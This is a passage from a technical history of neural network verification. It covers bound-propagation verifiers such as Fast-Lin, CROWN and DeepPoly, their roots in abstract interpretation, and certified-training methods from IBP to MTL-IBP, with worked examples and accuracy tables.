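Solving linear programs is much easier than searching over cases, but it still takes a lot of computation. The triangle for a neuron depends on that neuron's limits, l and u, and the tightest version of the method solves linear programs to find these limits for each neuron. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) found in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* that this was infeasible for a digit classifier with two layers of 1,024 neurons. A variant that needed less computation took 20.8 seconds per image.

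### Carrying lines back to the input

Weng and colleagues' own method, Fast-Lin, which needs no solver, took 0.16 seconds on the same images and certified distances only 9% smaller. Two later verifiers, CROWN and DeepPoly, follow the same procedure but choose the lines differently.

All three keep just one line above and one line below each unstable ReLU. The upper line is the top edge of the triangle. The lower line is as, where the slope a can be any number from 0 to 1. To find an upper limit for the output, the verifier goes like this:

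1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the ReLUs in the last hidden layer.
2. Replace each ReLU that has a positive weight with its upper line, and each ReLU that has a negative weight with its lower line.
3. The result is a weighted sum of values from the layer before. Repeat the replacement there, and continue until only the network's inputs remain.
4. Find the maximum of the remaining linear formula over the allowed inputs.

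The last step, finding the maximum, is easy. If each input may move by at most ε from its starting value, the maximum is the formula's value at the starting point plus ε times the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients.

The two-input network from the first section shows what the detour to the inputs gains. Its first output is y₁ = ReLU(z₁ + 3z₂), where z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and both inputs lie between −1 and 1. Interval arithmetic gave an upper limit of 8 and left the property y₁ ≤ 7 undecided. Both inner ReLUs receive values between −2 and 2, so their upper lines are

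z₁ ≤ 0.5(x₁ + x₂) + 1 and z₂ ≤ 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 1.

Substituting them gives z₁ + 3z₂ ≤ 2x₁ − x₂ + 4, which is at most 7. This proves the property without case splits, though only narrowly. The true maximum is 6, so y₁ ≤ 6.5 also holds, but the same bound would leave it undecided.

The order of the steps also matters when a verifier compares two scores. Singh and colleagues work through a small network, again with inputs between −1 and 1, in which DeepPoly bounds the first score between 1 and 5.5 and the second between 0 and 2. These ranges overlap, so they can't show that the first score is always higher. DeepPoly then treats the difference between the scores as one more neuron and traces it back to the inputs. A term that both scores contain cancels out, and the difference lies between 1 and 4, which proves that the first score is always higher.

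Each triangle has two lower edges, but DeepPoly keeps only one. Singh and colleagues explain that if it kept both, every neuron with a positive weight would have two possible lower lines, so a sum over p such neurons would have 2ᵖ possible lower bounds. The method was meant to avoid this exponential growth.

Without that growth, DeepPoly needs about n²L operations to bound one neuron in a network with L layers of n neurons. A whole layer takes n³L operations, and the network n³L². Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) give the same total for CROWN in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. Most of the operations are spent on the hidden layers, because the verifier has to bound each hidden neuron before it can draw that neuron's lines. The total is much higher than bounding with intervals takes, but doubling the number of layers only multiplies it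 by four.

### Choosing the slope

Any slope a between 0 and 1 gives a sound lower line, but some slopes give much better bounds. Fast-Lin sets a to u/(u − l), which makes the two lines parallel, so the upper and lower bounds can use the same set of coefficients. CROWN minimizes the area between the two lines by setting a to 1 if u is at least as large as |l|, and to 0 otherwise. DeepPoly uses the same rule, except that it sets a to 0 when u equals |l|.

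In the example, the second ReLU has l = −1.5 and u = 0.5, so CROWN and DeepPoly choose a slope of 0. For a general slope, the bound is

y ≤ 0.5x + 0.5 − a(x − 0.5).

The right-hand side is a straight line in x, so its maximum is at one end of the range. At x = 1 it equals 1 − 0.5a, and at x = −1 it equals 1.5a. The upper limit of y is the larger of the two, and it is smallest when they are equal, at a = 0.5.

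We can now give each method three claims to check. Two of them are true and one is false.

| Method | Upper limit of y | y < 0.9 (true) | y < 0.6 (true) | y < 0.4 (false) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 1 | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| Parallel lines, as in Fast-Lin (a = 0.25) | 0.875 | holds | unknown | unknown |
| CROWN and DeepPoly rule (a = 0) | 1 | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| Best slope (a = 0.5) | 0.75 | holds | unknown | unknown |
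| Linear program over the triangles | 0.75 | holds | unknown | unknown |

CROWN's rule of minimising area is a rule of thumb that helps on average, but here it does no better than plain intervals. Any slope between 0.2 and 0.6 would have proved the first claim. A slope of 0.5 gives a tighter bound on y than a slope of 0, even though it doubles the area between the lines. Area measures how well the lines fit one ReLU on its own, without accounting for the effect of the first ReLU, which moves y in the opposite direction.

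The best slope gives exactly the same limit as the linear program because duality connects the two methods. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2021) describes bound propagation as evaluating a single, generally suboptimal, point of a dual problem, which is a second optimisation problem in which every solution gives a valid bound on the first. Wong and Kolter had started from the dual of the linear program and, as Weng and colleagues point out, arrived at the same layer-by-layer procedure as Fast-Lin.

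No choice of slope can prove the second claim, because 0.75 is the best bound that separate triangles allow. The verifier gives this true claim the same answer as the false one. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*, which presents a faster version of DeepPoly, accurately labels this answer "Possibly non-robust". The only other possible answer is "Robust".

### What the early tools could prove

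The new verifiers handled far larger networks than Reluplex had. Gehr and colleagues used their verifier, AI2, to prove robustness properties of convolutional networks, the standard design for images at the time. These networks had 53,000 neurons, while an ACAS Xu network has 300. On fully connected networks with at least 1,200 neurons, AI2 took a few minutes to verify properties on which Reluplex spent hours.

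Network sizes alone exaggerate the progress, because the sets of allowed inputs were very different. Some of the ACAS Xu properties cover a large part of everything the aircraft might encounter. The AI2 experiments mostly tested the effect of making the brightest pixels of one image brighter. In one picture of an 8, this affects 84 of the 784 pixels, which still allows more than 10¹¹⁵⁴ different images. AI2 covered all of them in a single pass, but a small input set usually leaves most neurons stable, and bounds are tight where neurons are stable. Another AI2 proof allows changes of up to 0.3 in pixel brightness, but it covers only the images that one particular attack can produce from one picture of a 0, and these all lie along a line.

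Singh and colleagues reported that DeepZ verified 97% of cases on a network with 88,500 hidden neurons when each pixel could change by up to 0.1. It took 133 seconds on average. The share of cases a verifier can prove depends heavily on how the network was trained.

The papers on Fast-Lin and CROWN search for the largest ε at which their bounds still prove the network robust, instead of fixing ε and reporting the share of cases proved. The search tries a larger ε after a proof succeeds and a smaller one after a proof fails. It always ends with a number, so "unknown" never appears in the results, and a loose bound shows up only as a smaller certified distance. This probably made incompleteness easier to accept, because a tool that always returns a number seems to have answered the question.

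On a digit classifier with two layers of 20 neurons, Reluplex computed an exact average distance of 0.078 to the nearest misclassified input, measured by the largest change to any pixel. Fast-Lin certified 0.031, about two fifths of that, but was more than 10,000 times faster. For any ε between the two distances, the network is robust but Fast-Lin can't prove it.

Reluplex couldn't handle the larger networks in the study, so the only comparison for those networks is with attacks. The next table gives Weng and colleagues' averages over 100 test images for digit classifiers with 1,024 neurons in each layer.

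| Layers | Certified by Fast-Lin | Misclassified input found by attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0308 | 0.129 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.0222 | 0.148 | 7 |
| 4 | 0.0082 | 0.130 | 16 |

The true distance lies between the two columns. The attacked distance hardly changes as the network gets deeper, while the certified distance falls to about a quarter. On the tiny networks, the attack came within 20% of the exact answer. If it did about as well on the large ones, most of the gap comes from the bounds, which get looser with every layer.

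CROWN's choice of slope narrowed this gap only a little. On the same test images and four-layer network, Zhang and colleagues certified an average distance of 0.0100, 21% more than Fast-Lin, in 3.6 seconds instead of 1.5. This distance was still about a thirteenth of that at which the attack succeeded. For networks of more than 10,000 neurons, CROWN took about a minute on one processor core.

Fast bounds also have a theoretical limit. Weng and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always estimate the distance to the nearest misclassified input to within a factor of 0.99 ln n, where n is the number of neurons and distance is the sum of the absolute changes to the input values. Like the NP-completeness of exact verification, this is a worst-case result, and many networks may be much easier. It still means that a fast verifier can guarantee that its bounds are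 correct but not that they are close to the true distance, so users have to find out by experiment how close they are.

### The precedent in program analysis

Researchers had long accepted such bounds when analyzing ordinary programs, but accepting them was new in neural network verification. In 1977, Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced abstract interpretation, a general theory for reasoning about all runs of a program at once by replacing exact sets of values with simpler shapes that contain them. AI2, short for "Abstract Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence", applies this theory to neural networks. The intervals, zonotopes and general polyhedra it can use came from an existing program analysis library.

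The best-known industrial example is Astrée, an analyser that the Cousots and their colleagues developed in the early 2000s. It checks C programs for errors such as division by zero or reading past the end of an array, and Airbus has used it on flight-control software. If the analyser raises no alarm, the program is free of these errors, but an alarm may be false. Astrée's developers kept the number of false alarms low by adding shapes designed for the calculations that control software typically performs. Singh and colleagues similarly designed DeepPoly's lines for ReLUs and other common network functions.

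Program analysts had a stronger reason to accept false alarms than people verifying neural networks did. A program may contain loops that run for an unpredictable number of rounds, and no algorithm can decide for every such program whether it contains an error. A sound analyser that always finishes must therefore sometimes fail to give an answer. The neural networks in this section have no loops, and DeepPoly treats them as "straight-line programs". For ReLU networks, Reluplex had already shown that a complete method exists. AI2 applied a compromise that is unavoidable for programs to a problem where a complete method was possible but slow.

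Gehr and colleagues present their use of abstract interpretation as an advantage because it lets them "leverage decades of research" and any future improvements to the shapes used to bound a network's values. They also state plainly that the approach "may fail to prove the property when it holds".

### Why the authors gave up completeness

These groups all give network size as their reason. Gehr and colleagues write that methods that pass the network to a constraint solver "do not scale to larger (e.g., convolutional) networks". According to Weng and colleagues, exact approaches "only work on very small networks". Singh and colleagues call Reluplex "precise yet can only handle very small networks". Zhang and colleagues describe a certified lower bound as "a computationally feasible alternative" to the exact distance.

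These papers treat exactness as the ideal but describe it as out of reach for the networks they target. None argues that "unknown" is a good answer or that a decision would have no value. Their position falls short of a change of mind about what verification is for, so researchers could return to complete verifiers if exact methods become faster.

The networks they studied were mostly image classifiers, which suggests a difference in aims. Katz and colleagues wanted to help certify a particular aircraft system, where a single undecided property could hold up approval. Weng and colleagues started from the problem that stronger attacks had broken many of the proposed defences against adversarial attacks. The field lacked a measure of robustness that no future attack could overturn. A certified lower bound provides one, even if it is below the true value. Gehr and colleagues also used AI2 to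 compare defences. Undecided images do little harm to such a comparison if the verifier is about equally loose for every network, though the earlier example with a hundred images shows that it may not be.

The new verifiers were also arguably more rigorous than the exact ones in one respect. Singh and colleagues call both Reluplex and Fast-Lin "unsound for floating point arithmetic", and they designed DeepPoly, like DeepZ before it, to account for rounding. Users who cared most about never receiving a false proof therefore had a reason besides speed to prefer an incomplete tool.

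### Converts or newcomers

None of the people who wrote the papers on AI2, DeepZ, DeepPoly, Fast-Lin and CROWN had worked on the exact verifiers Reluplex or Planet, so the papers' authorship does not support the account that the field tried exact methods, found them too slow and changed its mind. AI2, DeepZ and DeepPoly came from a group at ETH Zurich with a background in program analysis. Fast-Lin and CROWN came from machine-learning researchers at MIT, the University of California and several partner institutions.

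The researchers behind Reluplex continued to work on exact verification, and in 2019 several of them published a successor, Marabou, which is also complete. But two of the five people who wrote *Reluplex*, Clark Barrett and Mykel Kochenderfer, also co-wrote the 2019 survey by Liu and colleagues, which places exact and approximate verifiers in one framework. The survey groups verifiers by whether they rely on reachability, optimisation or search, and treats completeness as one of several properties for comparing them. This shows that exact-solver researchers had accepted incomplete verifiers as legitimate tools, though not that they preferred them.

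Formal methods researchers were themselves divided over completeness. SMT solving and abstract interpretation both belong to formal methods, but practitioners of abstract interpretation had never expected completeness. The ETH group brought this view to neural networks, while machine-learning researchers reached a similar compromise from optimisation and complexity theory. By 2018 the groups were citing each other and comparing results on the same kinds of image classifiers.

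Some researchers did move, but the clearest cases are people who combined the two approaches. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* compared exact verifiers in 2017. Rudy Bunel and three of his co-authors on that paper also worked on the 2021 paper with De Palma, which develops faster ways to compute bounds and then uses them inside a complete verifier. They adopted the newcomers' methods but kept their original goal. Singh, Gehr and colleagues, who developed DeepPoly, moved in the opposite direction. In 2019, the same year they published DeepPoly, their paper *Boosting Robustness Certification of Neural Networks* combined their fast approximations with mixed-integer programming, the exact encoding they had set out to avoid, because it let them prove more.

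## Training networks so that bounds can verify them, 2017 to 2026

The verifiers in the previous sections analyze a fixed network. If their bounds are too loose for a proof, the user can only try a slower method. Certified training instead changes the network by training it on a loss built from a verifier's bounds, so that it becomes easier to verify while it learns its task.

Two networks can compute the same function and still differ greatly in how well bounds work on them. The previous section looked at

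y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5)

for x between −1 and 1. The true maximum is 0.5, but interval arithmetic gave an upper limit of 1, and even the best choice of lines gave 0.75. This network has exactly the same output:

y = 0.5 − ReLU(0.5 − ReLU(x))

The inner ReLU lies between 0 and 1. The outer one therefore receives a value between −0.5 and 0.5 and returns a value between 0 and 0.5, so y also lies between 0 and 0.5. Intervals, the crudest method in that comparison, now give the exact maximum because the second network avoids the subtraction that made them too loose on the first.

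*On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) cites a proof that interval-certifiable networks can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. In practice, though, the certifiable networks that training finds are often much less accurate than ordinary ones.

### Why a bound can serve as a loss

Gradient descent needs a number that changes slightly when the weights change slightly. An exact verifier's answer, "holds" or "violated", almost never changes with a tiny change to the weights, so its gradient is zero nearly everywhere. The exact minimum of the margin would give a useful gradient, but finding it takes a full search over cases. MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images, so a hundred passes over them would require six million searches. At one second each, these would take about ten weeks, and many exact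 searches take much longer than a second.

An interval bound is computed with multiplications, additions and ReLUs, just like the network's output, so ordinary training software can differentiate it. The bound also shows partial progress. If training lowers an upper limit from 8 to 7.5 and the proof needs 7, the verifier still returns "unknown", but the limit is closer to what the proof needs.

A loss computed from sound bounds is never smaller than the true worst-case loss over the allowed inputs. Adversarial training instead uses the loss at inputs that an attack finds, which can underestimate the worst case. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) give an example of an attack missing an error in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. They ran 200 steps of the PGD attack from each of 10 random starting points on a picture of an 8, and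 a small network still classified the worst result correctly. An exhaustive search, however, found an allowed change to the picture that made the network classify it as a 2.

People who train networks can respond to "unknown" by training further until the bound is good enough, so the answer is less of an obstacle for them than it was for the engineers in the collision-avoidance study.

### One training step

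Gowal and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, call their method interval bound propagation (IBP). For each training image, it goes like this:

1. Form the box of allowed inputs by letting every pixel move by up to ε.
2. Propagate the box through the layers with interval arithmetic, which gives a lower and an upper limit for every class score.
3. Build a set of worst-case scores from the lower limit for the correct class and the upper limits for all other classes.
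4. Compute the usual training loss twice, once on the network's ordinary scores and once on the worst-case scores.
5. Mix the two losses and adjust the weights to reduce the result.

The mixture is

L = κ · (ordinary loss) + (1 − κ) · (worst-case loss),

where κ is a number between 0 and 1. The loss is cross-entropy, which converts scores into probabilities and takes minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability.

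Suppose the correct class scores 3.5 on the unchanged image and two rivals score 2 and −0.25. The correct class has a probability of 80%, and the ordinary loss is 0.22. If the intervals are 2 to 5 for the correct class, 1 to 3 for the first rival and −1 to 0.5 for the second, the worst-case scores are 2, 3 and 0.5. With those scores, the correct class's probability drops to 25% and the loss rises to 1.37. With κ = ½, the mixed loss is 0.80. Training can lower it by raising the correct class's lower limit of 2 or reducing the first rival's upper limit of 3. Once the worst-case loss falls below ln 2, about 0.69, the correct class has a probability above one half even with the worst-case scores. It must therefore have the highest score, so the bounds prove the image robust.

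Gowal and colleagues also tighten the last step by bounding the difference between two scores directly, as DeepPoly does.

They found in experiments that ε has to increase gradually, because the method trains poorly if it uses the full ε from the start. A likely reason is that an untrained network's intervals are extremely wide at the full ε, so the quickest way to reduce the loss is to shrink the weights before the network has learned anything. They begin with ε = 0, where the worst-case scores equal the ordinary ones, and raise it slowly. Meanwhile κ falls from 1 to ½, so the network learns to classify before it learns to be provable. The final training ε can also exceed the test ε. Their best MNIST network for ε = 0.3 was trained with 0.4.

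Training with intervals is also fast. On a small MNIST network, one pass over the training data took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 seconds with IBP and 8.5 seconds with adversarial training.

To see how far the networks had adapted, Gowal and colleagues checked them again with an exact mixed-integer solver, allowing 10 minutes per image. On MNIST with ε = 0.3, intervals alone failed to certify 8.21% of the test images, including those the network misclassified. The exact solver reduced this to 8.05%, or by 16 images in 10,000. For CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, the figures were 68.44% and 67.96%. The exact solver made little difference in these two cases, but it helped more on CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255, where it reduced the uncertified share from 55.88% to 49.98%.

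On MNIST with ε = 0.3, one adversarially trained network withstood the attack better than the IBP network did, with errors on 3.73% of images against 6.12%. It may well have been the more robust network, but nobody could tell, because Gowal and colleagues could not prove anything useful about it within their time limits.

### The competing methods

Several groups had trained networks on bounds before Gowal and colleagues did, mostly with tighter bounds than intervals. Wong and Kolter (2017) used the parallel-line bounds that Fast-Lin and DeepZ also use. Raghunathan and colleagues (2018) used a semidefinite relaxation, which constrains products of neuron values as well as the values themselves and is practical only for smaller networks. DiffAI (2018), the ETH group's system for certified training, used the shapes from the group's verifiers, including zonotopes and intervals.

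DiffAI had already trained networks on intervals. According to Gowal and colleagues, their method differs from DiffAI's in its loss, its treatment of the last layer and, above all, its gradual schedule, without which interval training was unstable. They therefore succeeded by improving training with a known bound.

In 2019, several of the researchers behind CROWN proposed CROWN-IBP. It bounds the hidden layers with intervals, which are quick to compute, and uses CROWN's linear bounds only to trace the final scores back to the input. This avoids most of CROWN's computation. During training, a weight β gradually shifts the loss from these tighter bounds to plain interval bounds.

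The table gives early results as standard accuracy (the share of unchanged test images that the network classifies correctly) followed by certified accuracy. The first three rows come from Gowal and colleagues, who also list results other groups had reported. The CROWN-IBP figures come from *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026).

| Method | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
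|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU stability (Xiao and colleagues, 2018) | 97.3% / 80.7% | 61.1% / 45.9% | 40.5% / 20.3% |
| Parallel lines (Wong and colleagues, 2018) | 85.1% / 56.9% | 68.3% / 53.9% | 28.7% / 21.8% |
| IBP (2018) | 98.3% / 92.0% | 70.2% / 50.0% | 49.5% / 32.0% |
| CROWN-IBP | 98.2% / 93.0% | 71.5% / 54.0% | 46.3% / 33.4% |

The second row is for a faster version of Wong and Kolter's method. Gowal and colleagues list 59.3% certified accuracy for the original method on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, with ε = 0.01, compared with 62.4% for IBP.

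These networks differ in size, and the groups used different verifiers, so small differences in their results mean little. But IBP's lead over parallel lines at the larger values of ε is far too big for that to explain. Part of the lead comes from speed, because faster bounds leave more computation for bigger networks and for trying out settings. A pass over the MNIST data took 3.5 seconds with IBP and two minutes with the faster version of Wong and Kolter's method, and Gowal and colleagues could not train their largest network with that method.

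### Training for stable neurons

Xiao and colleagues, in the table's first row, trained networks for use with an exact verifier, a mixed-integer solver. They added a penalty for unstable neurons to the training loss, which left the solver with fewer cases to search.

Gowal and colleagues point out that the penalty gives no meaningful measure of certified accuracy during training, so a developer has to wait for the solver's results. Still, the method reached the best certified accuracy of its time on some tests. On MNIST with ε = 0.3, it reached 80.7%, far above the 56.9% that Wong and colleagues had reported in parallel work.

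Training on bounds also helped exact verifiers, even when that wasn't the aim. Gowal and colleagues trained a small MNIST network with Wong and Kolter's method and ran the exact solver on all 10,000 test images. It timed out on 3 images at ε = 0.1, 18 at ε = 0.2 and 58 at ε = 0.3. Certified training therefore made exact verification practical on small networks, so researchers didn't have to settle for "unknown" there.

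The case for bounds was stronger on large networks. Gowal and colleagues trained a network with 1.8 million hidden neurons on a reduced-size version of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The exact solver was too slow for this network, and they could certify it only with interval bounds.

### Why looser bounds often train better

Experiments repeatedly found that training on tighter bounds produced worse networks. Researchers had expected better ones, because a tighter bound proves more about a fixed network. Jovanović and colleagues tested this systematically with five relaxations on four image datasets, using the same relaxation for training and certification. The next table gives their results for a convolutional network on MNIST with ε = 0.3. They measured tightness on a separate, ordinarily trained network by counting how many images each relaxation could certify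 as ε grew.

| Relaxation | Tightness (higher is tighter) | Certified accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox (intervals for unstable ReLUs only) | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP bounds throughout | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| Parallel lines (DeepZ, Fast-Lin, Wong and Kolter) | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN and DeepPoly | 3.36 | 70.2% |

The order is almost exactly reversed. Intervals also certified the highest percentage in five of six combinations of network and dataset. The exception was a fully connected network on pictures of clothing, where CROWN-IBP bounds certified 41.1% and intervals 40.4%.

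If one relaxation is always tighter than another, it certifies every image that the looser one certifies, on every network. Jovanović and colleagues use this to prove that perfect training with the tighter relaxation would do at least as well as with the looser one. The trouble with training on tighter bounds must therefore come from how gradient descent optimizes the loss, rather than from the bounds themselves.

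They give two explanations, and a single neuron from one of their examples illustrates both. It computes

y = ReLU(x + w) + 1,

where x lies between −1 and 1 and w is a weight that training can change. For every w between −1 and 1, the true minimum of y is 1, and intervals give exactly this value.

CROWN sets the slope of its lower line by comparing the two limits of the ReLU's input, w − 1 and w + 1. If w is 0 or negative, the slope is 0 and the lower bound on y is 1. If w is slightly positive, the slope is 1 and the lower bound on y is w. The bound therefore drops from 1 to 0 as w rises past zero. Just before the drop, the gradient is zero, so it does not indicate that the bound is about to fall. Jovanović and colleagues call this a lack of *continuity*, and hBox has jumps of the same kind.

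Bounds from parallel lines have no jumps. For this neuron, the lower bound is (1 + w²)/2, which is a curve in w because the slope of the lines also depends on w. But each further layer divides and multiplies such expressions again, and the loss can develop many small hills and valleys where gradient descent gets stuck. Jovanović and colleagues call this *sensitivity* and measure it by the degree of the polynomials involved when the first layer's weights change. For intervals the degree is always 1. For parallel lines or CROWN on a network with three layers of weights and 100 neurons per layer, it can reach 60,000 in the worst case, though the real curves may be much simpler.

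Of the five relaxations, only intervals have neither problem, which fits the results. But with five relaxations and two yes-or-no properties, many explanations would fit. Jovanović and colleagues also tried to repair the tighter relaxations, but no repaired version beat intervals. For example, removing the jumps from CROWN made its bounds looser or introduced new jumps.

Their most direct test deliberately widened the intervals before each ReLU. Widening them by a fixed amount of 1 reduced certified accuracy on MNIST from about 86% to 80.0%. The next version used an amount that jumped repeatedly between 0 and 1, which always gives tighter intervals than the fixed amount. With few jumps, certified accuracy was 81.8%, slightly better than with the fixed amount. With a thousand times as many jumps, it averaged 57.0%, even though the bounds were still tighter. Tightness clearly matters, but something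 else can outweigh it. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the jumps, because the formula also makes the bound about a thousand times steeper between them.

### How well the paradox has held up

*Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) confirms that intervals still beat DeepPoly in ordinary certified training, in both standard and certified accuracy. It proposes smoothing the loss to make tight relaxations trainable. This supports the continuity and sensitivity explanation, since smoothing changes the loss surface but not the tightness of the relaxation. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, also report that training on tighter relaxations consistently does worse.

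The size of ε seems to matter, though. Jovanović and colleagues ran their main comparison only at large values, 0.3 for MNIST digits and clothing images and 8/255 for colour photographs. Gowal and colleagues had already found that Wong and Kolter's tighter bounds did slightly better than IBP at 2/255 on CIFAR-10. Kaulen and colleagues have since tuned both IBP and CROWN-IBP with the same automated search. The two methods reach about the same certified accuracy at 8/255, but at 2/255 CROWN-IBP reaches 60.9% and IBP 56.0%. CROWN-IBP's standard accuracy at 2/255 is also seven points higher.

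The best settings for β follow the same pattern. At ε = 8/255, CROWN-IBP works best when it has switched almost entirely to intervals by the end of training, while at 2/255 it works better when it keeps more of the tighter bounds. A small ε leaves fewer neurons unstable, so there are probably fewer places where the tighter loss can jump or bend. Looser bounds therefore tend to train better when the input sets are large, but this does not hold as a general rule.

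### The loss of ordinary accuracy

The main objection to certified training is that it makes networks less accurate on unchanged inputs. Gowal and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network classified 83.3% of unchanged test images correctly. Their IBP networks classified 70.2% correctly when trained for ε = 2/255 and 49.5% when trained for ε = 8/255. On the reduced ImageNet pictures, standard accuracy fell from 51.2% to 16.0%, and the intervals certified only 6.1% of images at ε = 1/255.

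Much of the lost accuracy comes from the formula for interval half-widths, r′ = |W|r, in which positive and negative weights both widen the intervals and never cancel. To keep the worst-case loss low, training has to keep the weights small, even where the network would be robust with larger ones. Training with such a loose bound therefore makes the verifier answer "unknown" less often, but it also makes the network less accurate.

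Later methods reduce this pressure by training on a loss that is no longer a sound bound. SABR, which Müller and colleagues published in 2023, first runs an attack inside the allowed box. It then places a smaller box around the point the attack found and propagates only that box with intervals, so the loss covers just the most dangerous part of the input set. If the smaller box is a tenth as wide as the original, its first-layer intervals are too.

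MTL-IBP, published by De Palma and colleagues in 2024, mixes two losses directly:

L = α · (interval loss) + (1 − α) · (loss at the attacked input).

The true worst-case loss lies between the two, and α sets how close the mixture is to each. Setting α = 1 gives pure interval training, and α = 0 gives adversarial training. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) describes the ability to cover this whole range as crucial to the best results.

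Unsound training does not invalidate the final proofs, because training only selects the weights, and a sound verifier then checks the finished network over the full input set. It does affect how much work remains for that verifier. To test their software, Kaulen and colleagues retrained CIFAR-10 networks for ε = 2/255 from published settings, checked them with CROWN's bounds alone, and also attacked them. The last column below gives the share of images for which the attack failed and the bounds could not prove robustness.

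| Method | Standard accuracy | Certified by CROWN | Accuracy under attack | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.4% | 53.2% | 57.5% | 4.3% |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.3% | 54.0% | 57.8% | 3.9% |
| SABR | 79.7% | 46.3% | 64.1% | 17.8% |
| MTL-IBP | 80.0% | 50.1% | 68.8% | 18.7% |

The two newer methods would have lower certified accuracy than earlier ones if they were judged by bounds alone. They do better only with a complete verifier, which keeps splitting cases where the bounds fail. For the original MTL-IBP network, De Palma and colleagues reported 51.4% certified accuracy with incomplete verification and 63.2% with complete verification. Early certified training made exact answers almost unnecessary, but its most accurate networks at small ε now need them to show their full certified accuracy. At ε = 8/255, where training has to rely more on the intervals, complete verification added less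 than one point.

### Accuracy in 2026

Part of the reported progress came from weak comparisons. *CTBENCH* (2024) retrained the main methods with the same schedules, careful tuning and the same verification. Almost all of them improved, and the advantage of the newer methods shrank. According to the figures Kaulen and colleagues list from *CTBENCH*, MTL-IBP's lead over IBP in certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.5 points to 0.1 at 8/255. At 2/255 it fell from 10.4 points to 8.4, so most of the improvement there was real.

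In 2026, Kaulen and colleagues argued that a single pair of accuracies is a poor way to compare methods, because each method can trade standard accuracy for certified accuracy. For each method and dataset, they ran 300 training trials with an automated search and looked for the *Pareto front*, the networks for which no other network found is at least as good on both measures and better on one. They checked a selection of these networks with α,β-CROWN, a complete verifier, usually with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The table shows, for each method, the network with the highest certified accuracy among those they list, again with standard accuracy first. Tiny ImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

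| Method | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, ε = 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 98.5% / 94.0% | 69.2% / 56.0% | 51.0% / 35.4% | 32.1% / 21.6% |
| CROWN-IBP | 97.9% / 93.3% | 76.3% / 60.9% | 52.5% / 34.4% | 30.8% / 22.2% |
| SABR | 98.8% / 93.6% | 80.2% / 64.4% | 54.9% / 35.0% | 40.6% / 28.9% |
| MTL-IBP | 98.7% / 93.7% | 79.9% / 64.5% | 54.2% / 35.3% | 39.8% / 30.7% |

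SABR can also reach 82.0% standard accuracy and 64.1% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. Its standard accuracy is close to the 83.3% of the ordinary network from 2018, although the two networks have different designs. The objection about lost accuracy has become much weaker at this small ε.

At ε = 8/255, certified accuracy has risen by only about three points since the first IBP results, and the best certified networks still misclassify nearly half of the unchanged images. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network for the same ε classified 87% of them correctly, but without a certificate. The choice of method makes little difference at this ε or on MNIST. With 10,000 test images, chance can shift a result by half a point, so the order of the four methods in those columns is almost meaningless.

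All of these figures are probably somewhat too high, because Kaulen and colleagues chose their settings on the test images, which they describe as common practice in the field. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 search with separate images for tuning, the results on the test images were almost always worse on both measures. They conclude that earlier evaluations had overestimated performance in the same way.

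Two 2026 methods try to recover more standard accuracy by learning from an adversarially trained "teacher" network. De Palma trains the certified network so that its last hidden layer produces values similar to the teacher's. Melis and colleagues instead train their network to give an attacked image the final class probabilities that the teacher gives the unchanged one, while a separate interval loss keeps the network provable. In a common set-up, they report up to 5.4 points more certified accuracy than with a hidden-layer comparison. Both papers claim improvements on the previous best methods, but De Palma acknowledges that provable networks still lose a significant amount of standard accuracy.

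The final check now takes a lot of computing time. Kaulen and colleagues needed 1,311 hours to verify their MTL-IBP networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255. When they cut the limit from 1,000 seconds per image to 100, the total fell to 208 hours and the Pareto front stayed the same. Kaulen and colleagues recommend training networks that can be verified quickly, instead of using ever longer time limits to verify a few more images. Ladner and colleagues list a benchmark called "challenging certified training" in the 2026 competition.

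## What is lost when the answer is unknown, 2018 to 2026

Certified training makes "unknown" less common by changing the network. A developer who has to verify a finished network doesn't have that option. The one-input network used earlier to compare bounding methods shows what the answer costs. It computes

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5)

for x between −1 and 1, and its largest output is 0.5. The best upper limit that separate triangles allow is 0.75, so the verifier answers "unknown" to the claim y < 0.6, which is true, and also to the claim y < 0.4, which is false.

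A developer who needs y < 0.6 has a correct network, and one who needs y < 0.4 has a faulty one, but both get the answer "unknown". The first has no proof and may spend weeks repairing a network that works. The second has no counterexample to replay or add to the training data, and may blame the answer on the verifier's imprecision and use the faulty network.

Both developers still know that y never exceeds 0.75, which may be enough if they can relax the requirement. For an image classifier, the equivalent is a proof for a smaller ε.

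### Checking for a real violation

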